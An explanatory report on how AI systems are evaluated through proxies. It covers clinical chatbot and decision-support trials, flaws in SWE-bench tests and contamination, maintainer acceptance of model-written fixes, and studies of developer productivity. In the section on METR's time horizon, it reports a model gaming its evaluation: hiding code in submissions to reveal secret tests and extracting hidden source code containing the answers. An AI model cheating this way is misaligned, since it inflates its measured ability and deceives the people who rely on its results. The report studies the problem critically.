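The experiment did not measure the interface's effect separately, since all three models used the same kind of chat window. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on one part of the interface, the instructions given to the chatbot. Its 802 participants, US adults preparing for their own medical appointments, all used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the same app. One group's chatbot had minimal instructions, while the other groups' chatbots were told to gather background, explain what to expect and build a list of questions for the doctor.

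With the detailed instructions, participants said they felt prepared in 74% of survey responses, compared with 57% for the minimal version. Doctors rated every step as comprehensive in 67% of the conversations they reviewed, compared with 51%. A developer can therefore improve the experience considerably without changing the model. The study provides less evidence about health, because Google ran it on its own product, only 460 of the 866 conversations have survey responses, and there was no group without a chatbot.

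Doctors' and patients' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated. Tan and colleagues tested for a correlation of more than 0.30, so a weaker one is possible, but doctors' ratings were still a poor substitute for patients' own.

### Fewer errors in Kenyan clinics

Clinicians know which facts matter and can judge a suggestion better than most patients, but they don't always benefit from a model either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

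Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, had the same problem. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. In the first version of Penda's tool, AI Consult, the officers had to click a button to get the model's feedback on a visit. They did so in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

Penda therefore redesigned the tool to run in the background each time a clinician finishes a part of the patient's record. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers optional advice, and a red alert requires the clinician to read it before continuing. Timing mattered because clinicians who received advice only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory had often already explained the plan and were reluctant to change it.

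*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the new version of the tool. Its authors include staff of Penda and of OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. When GPT-4.1 graded the same kind of errors, the reductions were 19% and 22%, so an evaluation that relied on it would have overstated the benefit by the doctors' standard.

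By the study's figures, the tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one in 18 visits and a treatment error in one in 14. Combined with the percentage reductions, these figures imply that about a third of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error and more than half had a treatment error. Yet in follow-up calls, only 4.3% of patients treated without the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% in the AI group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Many illnesses in primary care clear up even after imperfect treatment, so error rates are only a rough guide to how patients fare.

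The error count may also overstate how much the tool improved care, because the reviewing doctors saw only the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. A clinician who asked the right question but didn't record the answer could appear to have made an error.

### A trial that counted patients' outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool at Penda. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. The staff who phoned the patients didn't know which group each patient was in.

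| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospitalisations | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (95% confidence interval: 45% lower to 8% higher). The trial therefore neither showed a benefit nor ruled one out. Agweyu and colleagues had designed it to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice.

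Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But there was no clear difference between the trial's two groups in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied.

Much of the advice also went unused, as it had in the British experiment. Experts judged the model's output safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of 1,000 red alerts. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28% of them. Better alerts would help patients little if clinicians kept responding this way.

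Following chatbots' advice more often would also carry risk. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* cites a study of sixteen Kenyan clinics in which the model gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits, and clinicians at least partly followed them in 59% of those cases. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

The choice of outcome makes such tools hard to evaluate. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) says that an outcome such as death is more meaningful than a rating of notes, but harder to attribute to the model because many other things affect it. A study would also need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in rare events such as deaths or hospitalisations, according to Agweyu and colleagues.

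A short follow-up can also miss important benefits. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a Nairobi clinical officer credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. If she had sent the child home, a phone call two weeks later might well have recorded no treatment failure.

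## SWE-bench: code that passes tests and code that is accepted

SWE-bench, one of the most popular coding benchmarks, uses a project's own tests to check each fix that a model writes. But the project's maintainers would reject many fixes that pass, and some fixes that work fail the tests. These errors occur even though coding should be one of the easier fields in which to measure success automatically, since anyone can run a program and check the result within minutes, while medical advice may take weeks to show its effect.

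### From a bug report to a score

Open-source projects publish their code and let anyone propose changes, usually on GitHub. A user who finds a bug describes it in a post called an issue. A developer with a fix submits a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, reads the pull request and decides whether to merge it into the code, ask for changes or reject it.

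Each task in SWE-bench, released in 2023, starts from an issue that developers have already resolved in one of 12 Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, and it has to edit the code without seeing the tests. The evaluator then runs two sets of tests, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. The tests in the first set come from the original pull request. They fail on the old code and pass on the human repair, so passing them is supposed to mean that the fault is gone. The tests in the second set pass both before and after the human repair, and they show whether the model's fix has broken something else. A task counts as solved only if every test in both sets passes.

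*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes one such task. The issue is a request to stop a date field in the web framework Django from crashing when someone submits an extremely large year, month or day. A model might make the field return the submitted values, as it already does for other invalid dates. That would stop the crash but fail the test, which requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0", a value the issue never mentions.

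OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. It had 93 developers review 1,699 tasks, with three developers on each, and dropped a task if even one of the three found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified, including the Django task. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 500, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. Part of the rise came from easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. According to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), SWE-bench Verified became the standard measure of AI coding progress for new model releases.

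### What maintainers accepted

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these scores with maintainers' judgements. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 fixes written by five models for 95 tasks. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a fix, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style. In its main analysis, METR used only fixes that had passed the tests and assumed that the maintainers would have rejected all the others.

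Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with decisions their project made years ago. METR therefore also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%. To correct for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

corrected acceptance rate = raw acceptance rate / 0.68

A raw rate of 34% therefore becomes 50%. On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points above their corrected acceptance rates and 34.9 points above the raw ones. The two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the correction. METR summarises this as roughly half of the passing fixes being unfit to merge, though the share is about 42% on the corrected averages.

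The correction is uncertain because the 68% comes from only 47 human fixes, which gives it a margin of error of about 13 points either way. METR's confidence intervals leave this out, and including it puts the average gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which would make the 68% too high and the true gap smaller. Even a gap of 16 points would mean that the tests overstate how many fixes a maintainer would accept.

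Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting fixes: the fix did not resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Since a fix with poor style may still remove the fault, METR tested whether the gap mostly reflected fussy reviewing by counting a fix as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes were rated 80% or higher, but the models still scored only roughly half as high as they did on the tests.

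The faults also differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing fixes failed to resolve the issue. With Claude 4 Opus, the main change was from fixes that failed the tests to fixes that passed but were badly written.

The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is impossible to tell from the study whether their results reflect the project's standards or how strict the individual reviewer was.

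METR cautions that each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models because a real pull request would usually need tests.

The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so these models provide no evidence that the gap is widening.

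### Merged code in real projects

In practice, developers give feedback or repair the code themselves. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on 25,264 pull requests by coding agents in mid-2025. In 79% of them, a single developer read the agent's code, corrected it where necessary and handled the merge. About 81% of these were merged within the study period. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that 71% of 33,596 pull requests were merged, ranging from 43% for GitHub Copilot to 83% for OpenAI Codex.

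These rates are far higher than METR's, but they were measured under different conditions. Many of these developers had presumably asked for the change, chosen a task that suited the agent and edited the result before merging it. METR's maintainers judged unedited fixes that nobody on the project had requested. The merge rates are therefore better evidence that agents are useful with human help, while METR's figures better show how often maintainers would accept code that passes the tests if nobody edited it first.

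A merge is also only a proxy for code that works. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds that a merged change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes by agents that were meant to make a program faster. Nine produced no significant speedup or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so passing them was not evidence that the change worked.

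Reviewing such code also takes time. In a Linux Foundation survey, maintainers and contributors estimated that about a quarter of incoming pull requests were low quality or AI-generated, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026). METR suggests that the need to rework passing code makes it slightly less surprising that experienced developers were slower with AI in its earlier trial.

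### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

METR's study mostly looked for false passes. OpenAI looked for the opposite error, correct code that fails the tests, in its audit *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks.

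In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the issue did not specify. One task required a function named "get_annotation", which the issue does not mention, so a correct fix that used another name crashed the test. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description did not include. For example, the tests for one mathematics task covered all three faults repaired in the original pull request, although the description covered only one.

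The 59.4% is a share of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. OpenAI selected tasks that a model often failed, so the audit was bound to find mainly tests that are too strict. Tasks with weak tests are easier to pass, so they were less likely to be selected.

Aggarwal and Hu later used two language models to look for overly strict tests in all 500 tasks, after checking the models' verdicts against earlier human reviews. They flagged 23% of the tasks. The top 30 systems on the public leaderboard solved, on average, 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

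Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests' strict requirements and reran 2,186 fixes that had failed, of which 61% passed. That would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each system's total, or 7 to 12 percentage points. They present this as an upper bound, because a looser test can also let through a wrong fix. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes passed.

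For weak tests, they cite SWE-ABS, a study that added tests to the same benchmark. The new tests rejected about 20% of the fixes that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 systems. Those systems solved about 75% of tasks on average by Aggarwal and Hu's figures, so false passes would make up about 15 points of the score. False fails would lower the score by about 9 points at the median, leaving it only about 6 points too high, although the tests would misjudge up to a quarter of the tasks. The estimate is rough, since the new tests may have faults of their own.

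These results also cast some doubt on METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the tests. METR checked 27 issues and found only one where an acceptable fix had failed, but it did not choose the issues at random. If 9 points' worth of fixes failed wrongly, and maintainers accepted them at the same corrected rate as passing ones, METR's gap would shrink from 24 points to about 19.

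### Contamination

OpenAI's second finding was contamination, which occurs when a model is trained on a benchmark's questions or answers. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects, and many developers train their models on public code. To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns. Each model reproduced some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini gave the corrected rule for valid usernames and the line numbers where it belonged.

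Contamination matters more when tests are too strict. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required an "edit_only" parameter that the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Even a capable programmer would probably fail such a task without having seen the answer, so a weaker one who remembers it could score higher.

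A fix that a model remembers from its training data may work, but the score then overstates how well the model will do on faults that nobody has repaired yet. OpenAI's evidence shows that all three models had seen some of the material, but not how many points this added to their scores. The Decoder also points to a possible strategic motive for OpenAI, since calling a benchmark contaminated casts doubt on rivals' results. That is a reason to want outside checks, although OpenAI's examples include its own model.

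### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended *SWE-Bench Pro*, a newer benchmark from Scale Labs, in its place. To guard against contamination, Scale Labs took the public tasks from projects whose licences discourage use of the code in commercial products, and a private set from start-ups' own software. People also rewrote the issues and added lists of requirements to specify the behaviour that the tests check. The best models solved about 23% of the public tasks at first.

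The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a second audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), while software engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

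The audit sorted the faults into four kinds, and only one of them produces false passes.

| Fault in the task | What goes wrong | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | A correct fix fails because it differs in a detail nobody specified | False fail |
| Underspecified description | A fix does what the description asks and fails on a hidden requirement | False fail |
| Misleading description | A fix follows the description and fails because the tests require something else | False fail |
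| Low-coverage test | An incomplete fix passes because the tests never check the missing part | False pass |

Models can pass broken tasks. The best model scored 80.3%, so it failed 19.7% of the tasks. Even if all of those were broken, it must have passed broken tasks that made up another 8% to 14% of the benchmark. Low-coverage tests may explain many of these passes, since the engineers found such tests in 9.4% of all tasks and the agent review found them in 4.1%. The model may also have guessed or remembered the hidden requirements.

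Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish which tasks were broken, so others cannot recalculate a score that excludes them. He also notes that in April 2026 OpenAI had reported GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score despite attaching a warning about memorisation to it.

### Cheating and the time horizon

Even with sound tests, somebody has to decide what counts as a success. METR's own measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, in terms of how long a skilled person would take. METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its results:

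P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(b × (log t − log T)))

Here t is the length of a task, b is how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and T is the time horizon, the task length at which that probability is one half. For a strong model, the estimate of T depends heavily on a few very long tasks.

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one case, the model revealed the task's secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

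| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same model and runs. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a buyer who wants the work done within the rules, but this may understate the model's ability because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the cheating attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding them avoids both assumptions but removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide confidence interval. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

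### Do the scores still rank models?

A common defence of benchmarks is that they can rank models correctly even if every score is too high. METR partly accepts this, and does not claim that benchmarks are uninformative or that people should stop using them to compare models. Its maintainer study also provides a way to check the ranking, because METR calculated time horizons for SWE-bench Verified twice, once from the tests and once from the maintainers' decisions.

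| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The same model ranks first in both columns, and the model ranked last by the tests is joint last by the maintainers' judgment. GPT-5 falls from second by the tests to joint last by the maintainers' judgment, partly because its code was substantially worse than the Anthropic models' code. The estimates are rough because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks and gives task lengths only in broad ranges, so the two-minute differences may mean little.

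Correcting the tests also changes how systems rank. If all the fixes that passed the looser tests counted as solved, 28 of the top 30 systems would change rank, by up to 10 places. With the stricter tests of SWE-ABS, all 30 changed rank. Systems at the top of a leaderboard have similar scores, so even a small correction will change many of their ranks. A lead of two or three points on SWE-bench is therefore very little evidence that one model is better than another, though a large lead is reasonable evidence.

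### Maintainers' standards and models from 2026

Joel Becker, a co-author of the METR study, expects gaps of this size to close quickly. He argues in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* that even a tenfold shortfall would not last long, because capabilities are doubling every three to six months. He may well be right about the models, but their improvement would not make the tests a better measure of whether a maintainer would accept a fix, since the tests don't check for readable code or unnecessary changes.

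The closest thing to a maintainer review of models from 2026 is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source developers wrote for projects they maintain. For each task, the maintainer listed the conditions a fix must meet before it can be merged. A fix that misses any condition scores zero, and one that meets them all earns points for qualities such as style. One check runs the model's own tests on the old code, where they must fail. This would catch the empty tests reported in *Merged, Not Measured*.

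Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest scores at the launch in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Because each set contains the next, these figures imply scores of about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50. Scores depend on the choice of tasks as much as on the standard applied, so the low figure for the hardest tasks is a poor guide to how often maintainers would accept the model's work in general.

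One example shows how strict that standard can be. The task was to add a function that would print every warning in a program. Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, so users would notice no difference, but the fix failed because a later change to the function would have affected only the first line. A maintainer might reasonably insist that the function print every line.

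FrontierCode has weaknesses as evidence. Cognition sells a coding agent, and outsiders cannot check the tasks because the company has kept them private. The maintainers wrote the rules but did not review each fix, and a language model grades some of the criteria. The scores also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revision that gives a run zero if the model unfairly looked up solutions on the internet, and Cognition has since moved to version 2.0.

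Maintainers' accounts suggest that AI-written code has improved. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the pull requests to his project, a library for building text terminals. He writes that over the past year, AI-written fixes went from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right. This is one person's impression of one project, but he was judging changes that he would have to maintain.

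## Developer speed, code volume and finished software

A maintainer's decision shows whether a single fix is good enough to merge, and SWE-bench's tests often get this wrong. A company that pays for coding tools has the broader goal of finishing more software that its customers use, or the same amount at a lower cost. Companies judge their progress by several measures, listed here from those closest to the tool to those closest to the goal.

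| Measure | What it records | How it can improve without more useful software |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported speed | Developers' estimates of the time they saved | The work feels easier but takes as long |
| Time per task | Hours from start to finish | Developers pick tasks that suit the tool |
| Lines of code, commits | Code added and changes saved | The code is longer than necessary or needs repairs |
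| Pull requests | Changes sent for review | Reviewers reject them, or later ones repair earlier ones |
| Features finished | Tickets closed in a project tracker | Teams split the same work into more tickets |
| Releases | New versions published | The new versions contain trivial changes |
| Use by customers | Downloads, ratings or active users | Advertising brings in people who gain little |

Andrew Lau runs Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. In McKinsey's *Measuring AI in software development*, he sorts the measures into adoption, throughput and outcomes. He warns that a firm has not truly improved if coding speeds up while review lags behind.

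### METR's trial of 2025

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial that measured time per task and self-reported speed. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, 16 experienced developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists on major open-source projects. They estimated how long each task would take before METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for it. The developers recorded their screens and reported their time.

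Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, according to METR (2026). Yet they believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

*Study finds AI tools made open source software developers 19 percent slower* (2025) reports that, in the recordings, the developers spent less of their time coding, testing and searching for information, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted less than 44% of the generated code without changes. Waiting probably feels less like work than typing does, which could explain why they misjudged their speed, but the trial did not test this.

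The 19% figure is now out of date. It applied to early-2025 tools and to people who already knew large, mature projects well. The warning about self-reports will probably stay relevant for longer, because better tools don't necessarily make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without the tools.

### An experiment that developers avoided

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

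| | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The estimates now lean towards a speed-up, although both new intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it.

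Withholding tasks from a trial can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts seven of them to 9 hours each and the other three to 2 hours each. The total falls from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If the developer withholds the three tasks that AI speeds up most, the total for the remaining seven falls from 70 hours to 63, and the measured saving is only 10%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

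Time per task can also mislead when a developer runs several agents at once. Suppose two tasks would each take 2 hours by hand, but 3 hours with two agents working side by side. Time per task rises by 50%, but the developer finishes both in 3 hours instead of 4. METR's participants found it hard to say how long they had spent on a task when they worked on something else while an agent ran.

METR calls its own estimate "a bad proxy" for the real effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates the overall speed-up at 6% in the raw data and about 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a high estimate.

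If the question is only whether a tool makes a developer faster, time on real tasks measures the outcome itself, and random assignment should make the measurement trustworthy. It failed here because the tool had become popular. In the sepsis and health-risk cases, by contrast, researchers could expose a poor proxy by measuring something closer to the goal.

METR's possible remedies have drawbacks. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop people from withholding tasks, but it would deter even more of those who refuse to give up AI. Fixed tasks would prevent developers from choosing what to work on, but they would no longer be doing their own work. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay.

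### 718 firms before and after AI agents

Researchers can avoid the problem of refusals by studying firms that adopt AI in the ordinary course of business. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used Jellyfish data on 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The firms adopted AI at different times, which allowed a staggered difference-in-differences design:

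effect = change at firms that adopt − change over the same months at firms that have not adopted

For example, if pull requests rise by 30% at the adopters and by 7% at the others, the estimated effect is 23 percentage points. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. Chen and Stratton find this plausible because the adoption date depends partly on how long security checks and legal approval take.

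They measured finished work in Jira, a project tracker. A Jira issue is a piece of work that counts as resolved once the code is in use, and an epic is a whole project or feature. Assistants suggest code to a developer, while agents can complete longer tasks partly on their own.

| | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
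| Issues and epics finished | No significant change | No significant change; a rise above 12% ruled out |

The last row shows that finished work grew much less than the amount of code. Agents could still be useful, since the data are consistent with a 10% rise in finished work, which at a firm with 100 engineers would be like having ten more.

Jellyfish's own research is more favourable. Arcolano, in *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?*, reports that the firms that use AI most put 25% less effort into each epic than those that use it least. But firms that adopt AI quickly may have been more efficient all along. Chen and Stratton handle that problem better because they look at changes within firms.

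Their design also has a weakness, because 95% of the firms had adopted agents by the end of the period, leaving few to serve as a comparison in the latest months. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports the researchers' caution that adoption is recent and many firms are still working out how to use agents.

### The queue for review

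Chen and Stratton attribute the gap between code and finished work to code review, most of which people still do. Infobae reports that the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49% after firms adopted agents. Reviewers sent back nearly twice the share of pull requests for changes and left 35% more comments on each. The share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14%, less than the 23% rise in pull requests. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, 80% of the firms used AI for some of their reviewing by March 2026, but AI wrote only 23.3% of the comments.

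These figures imply that the queue grows by about 83%. In a steady state, the number of pull requests waiting equals the number that arrive each day times the days each one waits. With 23% more arriving and each waiting 49% longer, the queue becomes about 1.83 times as long (1.23 × 1.49).

However, a longer wait delays finished work without by itself reducing the amount. Once a queue stops growing, pull requests leave it as fast as they enter. If merging took 3.5 days longer, for example, a firm would lose about 4% of one quarter's output and nothing after that. Delay alone could therefore explain the missing features only if the queue were still growing or firms had adopted agents just before the data ended.

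Rework is a more likely explanation. When a reviewer asks for changes, the developer makes more commits and often adds more lines, so both counts rise without any new feature. The 30% and the 20% therefore partly measure the work of getting code accepted. When Jellyfish announced an early version of the study, it said that code quality did not seem to be suffering. The later finding that reviewers send back nearly twice the share of pull requests casts some doubt on this claim, although reviewers may also have become stricter because they trust AI-written code less.

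### From lines of code to downloads

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, when AI tools were less widespread. The table shows developers' activity after they had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done.

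| Measure | Level after adoption (1.0 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A firm that judged the tools by lines of code would see a seventeenfold gain, while one that counted releases would see 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If code and human effort have equal weight, the formula for one stage is:

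output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%, because somebody still has to check and release it. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the gain is limited whatever the weights are.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at how much customers use new apps. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, mildly in Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, has not risen in any of the four, and more of the new apps fail to reach even a modest audience.

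The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The data cannot show which explanation is right. The data also track trends over time without a comparison group, so they are weaker evidence than the estimates for individual developers. They leave out software that firms build for business customers or for their own use.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured as merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from a baseline of 21.2 a month to 44.3 in the tenth month after the announcement, a factor of 2.09.

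Engineers don't seem to have met this public target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, which is the risk Goodhart's law describes. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain in output. The gain began when each developer started using AI, and the announcement itself had little effect.

It is less clear how much of the increase was new work. At April 2026 usage levels, pull requests for new features were an estimated 2.1 times their earlier level, and those for bug fixes were 2.6 times theirs. A new feature that needs a repair adds two pull requests to the company's count instead of one. A rough check found no sign that developers were mostly fixing their own recent AI-written code, but He and colleagues had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether the fixes were for old defects or new ones.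 They also could not count finished features.

Reviewers came under the same pressure as at Chen and Stratton's firms. The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the baseline, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, which doubled the load on each. The company responded partly by having people review less of the code.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
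| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers reverse a faulty change only if somebody notices the fault, and the measure misses code that works today but is hard to maintain next year. The number of merged changes would be the same with or without these problems. *The Pulse*, from The Pragmatic Engineer, relays anecdotes from engineers elsewhere about similar habits, such as reviewers approving a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests written by people together with AI had no outside review or comment.

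The gain was also expensive. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

### Why the estimates differ

The three studies give different estimates of how much more code developers produce. Much of the difference comes from what each study compares.

| | Who | Compared with | More code | More finished work |
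|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton | 718 firms | Firms that had not adopted | Pull requests +23% | At most 12% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Over 100,000 GitHub developers | Similar developers a year earlier | Commits +180% | Releases +30% |
| He and colleagues | 802 developers at one company | The same developers before adoption, adjusted for company trends | Pull requests +46% (+109% unadjusted) | Not measured |

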